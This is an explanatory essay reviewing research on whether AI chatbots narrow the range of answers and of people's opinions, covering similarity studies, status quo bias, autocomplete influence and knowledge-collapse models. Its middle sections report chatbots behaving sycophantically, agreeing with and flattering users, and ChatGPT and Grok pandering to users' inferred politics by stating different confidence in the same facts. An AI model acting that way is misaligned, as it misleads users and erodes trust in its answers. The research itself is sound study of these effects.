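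Whether 0.8 is high depends on what similarity one would expect anyway. Answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but that is too low a baseline, because two answers to the same request share a subject, a vocabulary and a format. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) used Jiang's data to compare answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as "time is a river" and "time is a thief". These had a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of all pairs in one of Jiang's own tests. So the effect remains under a fairer comparison but is smaller than it first appeared. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the figure for unrelated requests as only a reference for the scale.

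The best-known example in *Artificial Hivemind* is a request for a metaphor about time, to which the answers seemed to form two clusters, rivers and weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues had an LLM label the metaphors in 2,150 of the original answers and found rivers in 90.2 per cent and weaving in 3.3 per cent, with a long tail of rarer images making up the rest. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor rather than two, which is hardly more varied. Time was also among the least varied of the twelve subjects they tried, so the example favoured the original claim that AI answers are narrow.

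Neither study establishes how varied people's answers would be. People might also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river since Heraclitus. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers in a small pilot, but abandoned it because they suspected that an LLM had written most of the submissions. *Who Owns That?* gave people and models the same ownership scenarios, and two models' answers were more alike than two people's. This is some evidence that models' answers are narrower than people's, at least on moral questions.

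### Valid answers that never appear

Similarity scores can't show which answers are missing. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* (Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar, 2026) starts from a list of valid answers and measures how much of it a model covers. Mathematicians know at least 200 proofs that there are infinitely many primes, but in ten attempts the models produced only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to name a famous physicist, they named about 6 per cent of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein.

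The six per cent figure is weaker evidence of narrowness than it seems, because 100 answers about one person each can cover at most a tenth of a list of 1,000 names. Many people would also choose Einstein. Stronger evidence is that ten answers to the same request contained, on average, only 1.9 to 4 different valid names out of a possible ten.

Kirsten and colleagues then asked for more names, excluding those already given. The models produced many that they hadn't offered by default. In the most extreme case, the default answers contained only a hundredth of the names that repeated questioning produced. But 22 per cent of the follow-up requests added no new valid name, and some models began to produce many invalid ones. Different models also favoured different people, so asking a second chatbot may help someone who wants another example.

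Many public questions have no list of valid answers, so in *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) track topic salience, or how often each topic comes up. They asked models from eight families for the best response to climate change, using 64 different wordings, and sorted the solutions into 48 topics. They then compared the models before and after post-training, the stage that turns a model that only continues text into a chatbot.

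Suppose a model mentions sea walls in 10 of 50 answers before post-training and in 25 of 50 afterwards. The odds of a mention have risen fourfold, from 0.25 to 1. Peter and colleagues estimate this kind of shift for each topic, allowing for differences between model families and wordings. The town could use the same method to check whether a chatbot's answers come to mention access for patients less often and cafés and cycle lanes more often, a change that might not show in a single diversity score.

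### Whether the findings conflict

The studies differ in what they count and in what they use as a baseline.

| Study | What it counts | What it compares the answers with |
|---|---|---|
| Wright and colleagues | Distinct claims | Pages from a web search |
| Jiang and colleagues | Similarity of whole answers | Answers to unrelated requests |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | Similarity, and how common each idea is | Answers with different ideas |
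| Kirsten and colleagues | Valid answers covered | A reference list |
| Peter and colleagues | How often each topic appears | The same model before post-training |

Studies appear to conflict most over whether AI answers are becoming more diverse. Wright and colleagues found that diversity was rising. Schaeffer and colleagues tested 15 models, including several from 2026, and found an average similarity of 0.805 between answers from the same model. This was close to the original result, which suggests that newer models had not become more varied.

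Answers can be very similar to one another and still have high Hill-Shannon diversity. Suppose a chatbot gives 50 residents the same answer, word for word, and the answer contains 100 different claims. The similarity is 1, the highest possible, but the Hill-Shannon diversity is 100. If each resident instead gets a different metaphor for time, the diversity is only 50, although no two residents have read the same thing. Hill-Shannon diversity rises when each answer contains more distinct claims and when the answers differ more from one another, but only differences between answers make people's information less uniform.

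In Schaeffer's data, for example, 132 of 750 answers about time listed several metaphors. With these included, the answers were as varied as if they had used 6.23 metaphors equally often, by the formula that Wright and colleagues use. Among the 617 answers that gave only one metaphor, the figure was 1.86. Newer models may score higher on Wright's measure partly because they write fuller answers.

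Dividing the diversity of all the answers together by that of a typical single answer separates the two effects. For the 50 residents with identical answers, this gives 100/100 = 1, as if there were only one answer. If the 50 answers had no claims in common, it would give 5,000/100 = 50. A council that wants to know whether residents are all hearing the same thing should report this ratio alongside the total.

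### Where the narrowness comes from

Some narrowing starts with the training text, which repeats some claims more often than others. Further narrowing happens when the model picks its words. Jiang and colleagues used a typical setting that discards the least likely words at each step, which together make up at most a tenth of the total probability. This can remove a rare claim altogether. But discarding words is probably not the main cause of narrowing, because Kirsten and colleagues found that more randomness did little to widen the range of answers.

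Peter and colleagues report that earlier research has most consistently identified post-training as the main cause of narrow answers. Suppose 60 per cent of raters prefer the river metaphor to the glacier. A reward model trained on their choices will score the river higher, and a chatbot trained only to maximise that score will always use the river metaphor. Developers usually limit how far the training can go, but it still pushes answers towards uniformity even when raters have only a modest preference.

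Jiang and colleagues found some support for this. They had 25 people rate each of several answers to the same request, and found that reward models' scores matched people's average ratings less well when people thought the answers were about equally good. Part of the drop is statistical, since any two sets of ratings correlate less when the answers being rated hardly differ. But if a reward model ranks equally good answers, training will favour one over the others.

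None of this fully explains why models from different companies resemble one another. Jiang and colleagues suggest that companies may share data sources or train on other models' output, but they did not test either explanation. Kirsten's follow-up questions help narrow down why a particular answer is missing. If the answer appears as soon as someone asks for alternatives, the model has learned it, and the cause is the later training, the settings or the way the chatbot presents its answers. If it never appears, the model may not have learned it.

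### A preference for existing policies

Advice can lean one way even when its wording varies. In October 2026, news reports described chatbots as reluctant to recommend change. The reports were based on *Large language models exhibit status quo bias in climate-relevant advice*, a paper by Seth Wynes, Aarya Shah and Victoria Milardović in *Environmental Research Communications*. Status quo bias is a tendency to demand stronger reasons for changing something than for leaving it alone.

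ScholarPeer's *Chatbots Lean Toward the Status Quo* (2026) tested six chatbots on 24 policy dilemmas, such as whether wind turbines should pause while birds migrate if this reduces emissions savings. The researchers varied the size of the trade-off from 1 to 100 per cent and presented each version once as a new plan and once as an existing one. Across 28,800 answers, the chatbots favoured going ahead about 70 per cent of the time when the plan already existed and 34 per cent when it was new.

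The paper also reports that the odds of a favourable answer were 7.5 times higher for existing plans, although favourable answers were only about twice as common (70 per cent against 34). These percentages alone imply odds about 4.5 times higher, so the larger figure probably comes from comparing versions of the same dilemma. The choice of chatbot explained only 6.2 per cent of the variation, so switching to another would not have helped much.

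A bias towards answering "no" could produce some of this pattern. In the turbine example, the chatbot advised against both introducing the pause and repealing it. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* describes an experiment in which models tended to answer "no" even after researchers reworded the question so that "yes" meant what "no" had meant. The models also favoured inaction more than people did. Asking both "Should we repeal it?" and "Should we keep it?" would help separate the two biases.

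Wynes and colleagues found no strong sign of the effect in advice on recipes or home heating. Some preference for existing policies is reasonable, because people have adapted to them and change has costs. In the University of Waterloo's *AI chatbots hesitant to recommend change* (2026), Wynes says such caution might be very good for proven medical advice, but not for the climate.

Diversity scores can miss status quo bias. Suppose two towns are identical except that one has already closed its high street. If a chatbot tells each town to carry on as it is, its answers look varied because they contradict each other. A test for status quo bias has to change only which option is already in place and check whether the advice changes.

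### When narrower answers are better

A model that stops making false claims will usually produce less varied answers. Peter and colleagues point out that post-training should also make text less toxic and closer to what the user asked for, which narrows it further. A resident who asks when the clinic opens needs one correct answer, so variety would be a fault.

Suppose an older model makes ten true claims about street closures, each with a share of 6 per cent, and 40 false ones with 1 per cent each. Its Hill-Shannon diversity is 34. A newer model makes twelve true claims with 8 per cent each and four false ones with 1 per cent each, and scores 14. The score has fallen by more than half, but residents now hear more true claims and far fewer false ones. If the council recalculates the scores without the false claims, the older model gets 10 and the newer one 12.

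Checking this on real answers would require people to mark a random sample of claims as true, false or disputed, without knowing which model produced them. They should pay particular attention to the claims that have disappeared. The narrowing is an improvement if most of these were false, but if they were true but rare, such as the fact that some patients can reach a clinic only by car, the answers have lost accurate information. Disputed claims need separate treatment, because a forecast or a judgement about what matters isn't an error just because few people share it.

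The same check should cover the web pages, since a search can also score well by returning nonsense. Wright and colleagues did not separate true claims from false ones, so we can't tell from their results how much of search's lead, or of the rise since 2022, is useful knowledge.

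## Measuring whether people's opinions become more alike

People's opinions may not become more alike even if a chatbot gives a narrow range of answers. Residents may ignore what it tells them about the high street, or it may tell the cyclist and the shopkeeper whatever each already believes, which would push them further apart. Only experiments on people can show whether opinions become more alike, and some of the best-known ones measured which way opinions moved but not how varied they were afterwards.

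### What a test has to measure

Suppose five residents rate their support for closing the street from 0 to 10, use a chatbot, and then rate it again. The table shows three possible results. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how widely the ratings spread around their average.

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
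| Everyone moves up by one | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Everyone moves halfway to the middle | 3.5, 4.5, 5, 5.5, 6.5 | 5 | 1.0 |
| The two sides move apart | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 5 | 2.8 |

To tell whether a chatbot has made a town's opinions more alike, a researcher needs to compare the spread of residents' ratings before and after they use it. Comparing only the averages could miss the change, because if everyone moves halfway toward the average, the spread halves but the average stays the same. The average can also change without opinions becoming more alike, as when everyone's rating rises by one point.

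A test also needs a control group that uses no AI, because people change their answers for other reasons. If the standard deviation falls from 2.0 to 1.7 among chatbot users and from 2.0 to 1.8 in the control group, the chatbot accounts for a fall of only 0.1. Comparing two chatbots can't replace the control group, since both or neither might narrow opinion.

Asking for people's opinions beforehand as well as afterward shows whose opinions changed, and whether opposing sides moved closer together or swapped positions. But people who give extreme answers the first time tend to give milder ones the second time, partly because some of the first answers were careless. This effect, called regression to the mean, can look like convergence. The control group shows how much of it to expect.

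If opinions roughly follow a bell curve, a study needs only about 700 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 10 per cent fall in the standard deviation. Researchers should also ask people for their reasons, because ratings can stay just as varied while everybody starts giving the same two arguments.

### A flattering chatbot that brought people closer

The broadest evidence comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), in which Conlon and Schwardmann gave each of 1,510 American adults ten decisions from a set of 30. For example, participants had to estimate a tax bill, split savings between a bank account and shares, or decide how much of $3 to give a stranger. Other economists had already assembled the set, so Conlon and Schwardmann couldn't pick tasks that suited a hypothesis.

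Participants first said which way they were leaning. For each decision, the researchers then randomly assigned them to no chat, a chat with an ordinary chatbot, or a chat with one instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-5.2 or GPT-4o, and a typical conversation lasted three minutes. Participants then made their final choice, usually with real money at stake.

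The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic: it told people what they wanted to hear. Of the considerations it raised, 62 per cent supported the user's leaning, and in all 30 tasks it tended to agree with users and flatter them. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers, in fields from economics to computer science, how such a chatbot would affect people's choices. Of these, 82.3 per cent predicted that it would drive the two sides further apart. The survey had just asked them about sycophancy, which may have made them more likely to predict this.

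The two sides moved closer. Without AI, the choices of people who leaned in opposite directions differed by 1.03 standard deviations on average. After a chat with the ordinary chatbot, the gap was 0.22 standard deviations smaller, or about a fifth. The estimated gap was smaller in 25 of the 30 tasks. The only task with even marginally significant divergence was deciding how much to pay for two bags of coffee.

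Some of the narrowing is probably an artefact of three tasks that offered only two options. In those tasks, a person who already leans towards "yes" can only stay there or switch to "no", so any wavering moves the two sides closer. When the researchers replaced the choices in those tasks with participants' confidence in each option, the average narrowing fell from 0.21 standard deviations in the matching analysis to 0.13.

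The gap between two camps is also only part of the variety in a population, because people in the same camp differ too. If the camps are equal in size,

total variance = average variance within the camps + gap² / 4

Conlon and Schwardmann scaled choices so that the total variance without AI was 1, so the gap between the camps contributed 1.028²/4 ≈ 0.26 to the variance without AI and 0.812²/4 ≈ 0.16 after a chat. If the variance within each camp stayed the same, the total variance fell by about 10 per cent and the standard deviation by about 5 per cent. But a rise of 13 or 14 per cent in the variance within the camps would have cancelled that fall. The experiment is good evidence that opposing camps moved closer, but weaker evidence that choices became less varied overall.

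Making the chatbot more flattering removed the convergence. When 77 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's side, the gap was only 0.03 smaller than without AI, which could easily be chance. So flattery pushes people apart, but even this much didn't leave them further apart than people who used no AI.

Commercial chatbots seem less extreme. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies, including those behind the leading products in September 2026. Every model gave more supporting than opposing arguments, but none was as one-sided as the flattering version, and they found no upward trend since 2024. Participants also rated the more flattering chatbot as slightly less useful and less enjoyable. This is mildly reassuring, but ratings of a three-minute chat may not predict what people will keep using for a year.

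### How much of the convergence was learning

People who learn the same facts should end up closer together, but so will people who copy the same mistake. For questions with a correct answer, an identity separates the two:

average squared error = (average answer − truth)² + variance

Suppose the shops' takings will fall by 10 per cent, and four residents predict falls of 0, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The variance of their predictions is 125 and the average squared error is 150. One chatbot moves their predictions to 8, 10, 12 and 14 per cent, and another moves them to 24, 26, 28 and 30 per cent. The variance falls to 5 in both cases, but the average squared error falls to 6 with the first chatbot and rises to 294 with the second.

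Seven of the 30 tasks had a correct answer. On these, talking to the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so at least some of the convergence was learning. The sides also converged more when the chatbot stated more facts and when it mentioned a number close to the correct answer. Longer conversations didn't bring more convergence, which is evidence against the idea that participants just used the time to think again. But these comparisons are correlations, because the researchers didn't randomly vary the facts the chatbot mentioned.

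Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that the slanted advice helped because people expect flattery and allow for it. A woman who knows that a chatbot usually shifts its advice one point towards what she wants to hear can subtract that point. If it shifts the advice by three points and she still expects one, the advice remains two points off after she corrects it. This would explain why the more flattering chatbot produced less convergence, and why people who used AI at least weekly converged more than people who used it less often.

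Choices converged by a similar amount in the 23 tasks without a correct answer, but it is harder to say why. Participants became more confident that they had chosen what was best for them, which would make sense if they had learned something useful. However, a fluent adviser with nothing useful to add might also have made them more confident. A participant who gives a stranger more of her $3 after a chat may have noticed a consideration she had missed, or she may have adopted the model's usual idea of a fair split.

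The published results don't show how much shared facts and imitation of the chatbot each contributed. Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to chatbots that give different default advice on the same question. If everyone ended up with roughly the same opinion, shared facts would be the likelier explanation. If each group ended up near its own chatbot's default, people would mostly be imitating it. Researchers would probably have to instruct the chatbots to give different advice, because models from different companies tend to give similar answers.

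### Writing suggestions and history summaries

AI can also influence people who never ask for its advice. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. The researchers gave some of them a writing assistant set up to argue one side. The assistant changed both what people wrote and the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

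Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others followed this with two experiments, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes the designs. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided, another saw autocomplete suggestions that favoured testing, and a third read a list of the AI's arguments before writing. In the second, 1,097 people gave their opinions weeks before writing about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking.

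People who saw the suggestions moved towards the AI's side by almost half a point on a scale from 1 to 5. In the first experiment, this included the roughly 30 per cent who accepted none of the suggested text. Reading the list of arguments had a weaker effect, so new information can't fully explain the shift. In the second experiment, the control group's opinions didn't change.

Few people noticed the influence. About three quarters of those who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. The researchers warned people about the bias, either before or after they wrote, but "nothing helped", says Mor Naaman, one of the team, in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

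These are careful experiments, with control groups and, in the second, opinions from before and after. But they report average shifts, and if everyone moves by half a point, people disagree as much as before. The ends of the scale can also make opinions seem to converge when they haven't. If five people at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 each try to move up by half a point, they finish at 1.5, 2.5, 3.5, 4.5 and 5, because the scale stops at 5. The standard deviation falls from 1.41 to 1.28, although the true shift was the same for everyone. The researchers also chose the bias, so the experiments show what a slanted assistant can do, which may be more than ordinary products do.

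*How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) studied a model's own slant using factually accurate summaries of history. The 1,912 participants read about a general strike in Seattle in 1919 and student protests in 1968 over the representation of ethnic minorities. The summaries came from Wikipedia or from GPT-4o, which wrote default, liberal and conservative versions. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored these opinions from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

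| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

A shift of 0.14 standard deviations is small, but it could matter in a close vote. If opinions followed a bell curve and the Wikipedia readers would have split evenly in a referendum, readers of the default summaries would have split about 56 to 44. The opinions of the summary readers could still have been just as varied as those of the Wikipedia readers.

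Shu and colleagues didn't ask for opinions beforehand or report how the spread changed, but their results by political group give some indication of whether opinions became more alike. The liberal framing moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by almost the same amount (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points), leaving the groups about as far apart as before. The conservative framing moved conservatives by 0.17 points and had no clear effect on anyone else, which would have widened the gap between conservatives and liberals. A slanted source can make opinion more varied if only the people who already agree with it respond. The data are public, so someone could check the full spread in each group.

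The choice of events probably helped produce an effect. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that well-known events such as the September 11 attacks would probably have produced no shift, because people already have firm views about them.

### When the chatbot adapts to the user

In all these writing and history experiments, the AI's slant didn't depend on who was reading. A chatbot that infers its user's politics could slant its answers differently for each side.

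*AI Pandering* (2026) tested whether ChatGPT and Grok shift towards users' political views. LLMs played users with various political outlooks and discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots over several turns, without ever stating their ideology. The chatbots recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. They moved towards the user's starting view in 60 to 90 per cent of conversations, and the effect was strongest with the most extreme personas.

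Because the users were simulated, this is evidence about what chatbots say, and it can't show that real people drift apart. *DeliberationBench* provides some evidence that they do, as one-to-one conversations about policy increased the spread of people's opinions. But Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment on four polarised political issues in which standard models had no effect on attitudes. The topics may explain much of the difference between these results. A chatbot can offer useful facts about a tax bill, but people's views on immigration are often part of their identity. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery might do more harm on questions of identity.

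A simple model shows when tailoring would outweigh the effect of a common source. Say that a chatbot's usual position on some question is *m*, and that it gives a user with opinion *x* the answer

*m* + *k*(*x* − *m*)

The number *k* is the degree of tailoring. At 0 everyone gets the same answer, at 1 each user gets her own opinion back, and above 1 she gets an exaggerated version of it. If users move a fraction *a* of the way towards the answer, the spread of opinions is multiplied by

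1 − *a*(1 − *k*)

For *a* = 0.2, the spread of opinion falls by 20 per cent with no tailoring, falls by 10 per cent at *k* = 0.5, stays the same at *k* = 1 and grows by 10 per cent at *k* = 1.5. Tailoring therefore widens the spread only when the chatbot's opinion is more extreme than the user's. A chatbot can mostly agree with people and still make their opinions more alike, as the ordinary chatbot did in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. The more flattering one left the gap at 97 per cent of its normal size, roughly what would happen if it repeated people's own opinions to them or if they ignored it.

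The effect of sharing one source should therefore outweigh the effect of tailored answers when a chatbot knows little about the user and the user knows little about the subject, as with an obscure strike or the capacity of a ring road. Tailoring has more scope when the chatbot remembers months of conversation and the subject is political. Both effects can occur in the same town. If moderate residents get roughly the standard answer and the most extreme get their own views back with added confidence, moderate views will become more alike while extreme views stay the same or become more extreme. The standard deviation alone could hide this, so researchers should also report how many people hold extreme positions.

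The model also assumes that everyone's chatbot has the same usual position. If conservatives and liberals chose different chatbots with different slants, each group could become more uniform while the two groups moved further apart.

Tailoring may affect whom people talk to as well as what they think. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (Huq, Claggett and Shirado, 2026), 711 people discussed divisive political topics in small groups and could move between the groups. AI-suggested messages based only on the user's own stance hardly changed how much people sorted themselves by opinion. Suggestions that also took account of what others in the group thought reduced this sorting. Just telling people to communicate that way had no detectable effect. Huq and colleagues measured who stayed in a group with whom, and people in a mixed group can still disagree,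 so this kind of AI help might bring people together without making them think alike.

### Ideas, style and belief

Researchers have measured variety more directly in creative work. The meta-analysis *Does generative AI make us think alike?* (de Rooij and Biskjaer, 2026) pooled 61 results from 19 studies that compared people working with and without generative AI, and found that AI made different people's work more alike. The conference version, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), puts the effect at 0.334 standard deviations, which is small. If similarity scores follow a bell curve, about 63 per cent of AI-assisted pieces would be more like other people's work than the average unassisted piece.

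Dolan (2026) explains in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform* that the effect was strongest when people had to find ideas for a specific problem, such as improving public transport. It was weaker in more open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. A council that asks residents what to do about its high street is setting a specific problem, so with AI they might send in better proposals but fewer distinct ones. A few of the studies also suggest that people's ideas remain more alike in later tasks that they do without AI, but de Rooij and Biskjaer call this evidence preliminary.

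People's proposals don't necessarily reflect their beliefs, though. A resident who suggests a bus lane because a chatbot mentioned it may not care much whether the council builds one. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue more broadly in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* that LLMs could narrow how people write, what perspectives they take and how they reason. Their evidence is most direct for writing. They cite research showing that writing style has become less varied on Reddit and in scientific papers, and that college application essays written by LLMs vary less than human ones and resemble those of affluent applicants.

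For perspectives, many of the studies they cite tested the models' own output, such as whether a model can reproduce the range of views within a group. For reasoning, they worry that the explicit, step-by-step style developers encourage in models could discourage people from reasoning more intuitively. This is plausible, but it depends on people picking up a model's way of thinking along with its way of writing. The autocomplete experiments partly support this link, because writing with a slanted assistant changed people's attitudes. They don't show whether millions of people writing with similar assistants would come to hold a narrower range of views.

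### Whether the changes last

*Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) argues that AI will mostly reinforce people's existing habits, that most people will keep following very little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will be hard to achieve. The experiments above do little to contradict this forecast, because most of them measured opinions or choices within minutes of people using the AI. Karell thinks the effect of slanted summaries could compound with frequent use, according to Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026), but nobody in that study read more than two summaries.

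The best evidence of a lasting effect comes from chatbots designed to change minds. *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025) reports an experiment in which 811 Americans rated their support for US aid to Ukraine from 1 to 7, then talked to a chatbot for up to six minutes. One version was designed to bring people to the midpoint of the scale, and the other to make them feel validated. Afterwards, polarisation was about 20 percentage points lower with the first version than with the second. The difference was still statistically significant a month later, in a follow-up disguised as an unrelated survey, which 70 per cent of participants completed.

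So a single short conversation can have an effect that lasts for weeks. The size of the effect compared with no AI is less certain, because the validating chatbot was instructed to strengthen people's confidence in their opinions. Walter's second experiment, with 838 people and a question about immigration, had no untreated group. An AI, paid human persuaders and a written list of arguments each reduced polarisation by about 10 points from where people had started. Because Walter had excluded everyone who began at the midpoint, people could drift into the middle between the two surveys but not out of it, so some of the 10 points may be regression to the mean.

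The written list did about as well as the conversation, which fits the sceptics' view that AI has no special power to change firm political opinions. But their argument is weaker for subjects on which people have few other sources and no firm opinion. Most residents have probably never thought about how much traffic the ring road can carry, and a chatbot's answer may be the only one they hear. To find out whether that answer has a lasting effect, the council could question the same residents again a month later, including some who had used no AI, and compare the spread of their answers as well as the average.

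## Judging the risk of relying on one system over time

A month is still a short time to judge a source that people may use for decades. Harm could build up over the years even if every answer is good. For example, a chatbot that accurately lists the three main effects of closing a street may teach each resident more than a single article would. But if everyone reads the same list, residents have less to tell one another, and few will hear about effects it leaves out, such as those on patients who have to drive to the clinic.

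Knowledge collapse is a progressive narrowing of the information people have access to or use, as more of it comes through AI. Most of the evidence for it comes from mathematical models and simulations, so the findings depend heavily on their assumptions.

### Cheap answers from the middle of the range

*AI and the Problem of Knowledge Collapse* (Peterson, 2024) represents everything there is to know about a subject as a bell-shaped curve, with common ideas in the middle and rare ones in the tails. In its simulation, 25 people repeatedly choose whether to learn from a full source, from AI or not at all. A full source, such as an archive or a whole book, gives a random point from the whole curve. AI costs less but gives only points within 0.75 standard deviations of the middle, which leaves out more than two fifths of the curve.

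Public belief is a smooth curve fitted to the 100 most recent points people have found. People earn more if their point moves public belief closer to the truth, so rare knowledge becomes more valuable when others neglect it. But they can judge each source's value only from recent results, and they revise their estimates slowly. Every ten rounds, a new generation arrives and assumes that existing public belief covers the full range of knowledge, and the limits on AI's answers tighten to match.

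Peterson measures how far public belief *p* is from the truth *q* with the Hellinger distance,

*H* = √(½ ∫ (√*p* − √*q*)² d*x*)

which is 0 if the curves are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. After nine generations the distance was 0.09 if AI cost as much as a full source, 0.22 if it was 20 per cent cheaper, and 0.40 if it was half the price. Peterson's main result is that the 20 per cent discount left public belief 2.3 times as far from the truth. For the 50 per cent discount the paper gives a ratio of 3.2, but the distances imply about 4.4.

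The loss keeps growing because new generations replace old ones. Suppose the curve is normal, everyone uses only AI, and AI leaves out everything more than 0.75 standard deviations from the mean. Public belief then has 42 per cent of the true spread, and without new generations it stays there. If a new generation takes this narrower curve for the whole, and AI applies the same cutoff to it, the spread falls to about 18 per cent of the original, and then to 8 per cent with the next generation. The people in Peterson's simulation lose less because they still use some full sources, but there too the narrowing stops if there are no new generations.

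The simulation assumes that AI answers are narrow, so it can't be evidence that they are. When the simulated AI left out only ideas more than two standard deviations from the middle, the harm was minimal. Real chatbots may be starting to leave out less, since the variety of claims in their answers has grown by one measure. They can also produce rarer answers when someone asks for more, which the simulated AI never does. In the simulation, the loss was also smaller when people noticed sooner that neglected knowledge had become valuable. The generational assumption is harder to judge. A student who has always used chatbots might think they cover everything worth knowing, or might learn at school that they don't.

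### Learning from a model that learned from you

Developers train chatbots on what people write and on which answers they prefer, and people then learn from the chatbots. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens if neither side accounts for its influence on the other. The paper offers a proof, a simulation and some observations of real users, and these differ a good deal in strength.

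In the proof, a group of people and one AI all estimate an unknown number, such as the percentage by which the shops' takings will fall. Each round, every person makes a new measurement, with some random error, and tells the AI her current estimate and how sure she is of it. The AI combines everyone's estimates and reports the result. She treats this result as new evidence, even though it already includes her own estimate. The AI then learns from her revised estimate, so it counts the same evidence again.

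Let *n* be the number of people, *λ*₁ the weight that the AI gives to each person's stated certainty, and *λ*₂ the weight that each person gives to the AI's. Qiu and colleagues prove that everyone's estimate converges on the truth if

*n* × *λ*₁ × *λ*₂ ≤ 1

and that it converges on something else if the product is greater than 1. Above that threshold, the repeated counting multiplies the weight of the early measurements, while new ones arrive at a steady rate. The group becomes more and more certain of whatever its early evidence suggested. This is lock-in, in which a belief becomes dominant and new evidence can hardly shift it. With 1,000 residents, both weights need only exceed about 0.032.

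This threshold is so low because the AI adds up everyone's certainty as if each person had separate evidence, which is also why multiplying probabilities fails for a whole town. If the AI averaged their certainty instead, *λ*₁ would be 1/1,000, and lock-in would require *λ*₂ to be above 1, so residents would have to trust the AI's stated certainty more than their own. The theorem also doesn't predict how wrong the group will be. If 1,000 residents' first measurements are each independently off by about 10 points, their average is typically off by only 0.3 points, and getting stuck at that average would do little harm. A mistake that most of them shared at the start would be much more serious.

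In Qiu and colleagues' simulation, an LLM played 100 people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and the same LLM played an expert who could see all their opinions. The simulated people repeatedly consulted the expert and revised their views. On all four topics, their views ended up close together near one end of the scale. But the researchers had told them to trust the expert and gave them no other source of evidence. Simulated groups also agree too easily, as Shao's replays of human discussions showed. The simulation therefore shows that the loop can work, but it is a poor guide to how strong the loop is among people.

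Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' own messages, drawing on 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with versions of ChatGPT over about a year. The trend in variety turned downwards at each of three model updates. Over the whole period, though, variety fell in messages to GPT-4 and rose in messages to GPT-3.5-turbo. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, all six measures of variety pointed to a decline after updates, but only two results were statistically significant. A new version might also change who uses a chatbot or what they use it for, and people's requests don't necessarily reveal their beliefs. Qiu and colleagues say they aren't certain why the drops occurred.

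Better data might still miss part of the loop. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them herself. Software that detects AI-written text would not flag the article, even though ChatGPT supplied its substance. The paper notes that writers who all rely on Google's top results create a similar loop without AI, but that AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

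Retraining a model on its users' output doesn't always make the users more alike. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) analyses writing style, and assumes that each author is drawn partly to the model's style and partly to a style of her own that never changes. Suppose two residents would naturally use formal phrasing in 20 and 80 per cent of their sentences, and each settles halfway between her own style and the model's. If the model stays at 90 per cent, they end up at 55 and 85. If developers keep retraining it on the pair's writing, it moves to 50, and they end up at 35 and 65. Retraining changes the norm, but the residents are 30 points apart in both cases.

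That result depends on the residents' own preferences staying fixed. If each resident came to prefer the style she had ended up with, the gap would keep halving, much as it shrinks across Peterson's generations. Timing can matter as well. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (2023) studies people who find it takes effort to tell an AI exactly what they want, so they accept something more typical, which then becomes training data. It proves that, from the same starting level of effort, variety can either recover or disappear for good, depending on how the effort required changes over time. If it falls only after everyone's output has become identical, variety does not recover.

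### When people stop working things out

Knowledge could also decline without any retraining. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model people whose effort both solves their own problem and adds a little to general knowledge. For example, a programmer who tracks down a rare bug may post an explanation that helps others. If AI gives her an accurate solution, she loses her main reason to investigate, and others don't get her explanation.

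Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, give a simplified version in which next year's general knowledge is

*G*′ = (1 − *δ*)*G* + *λe*

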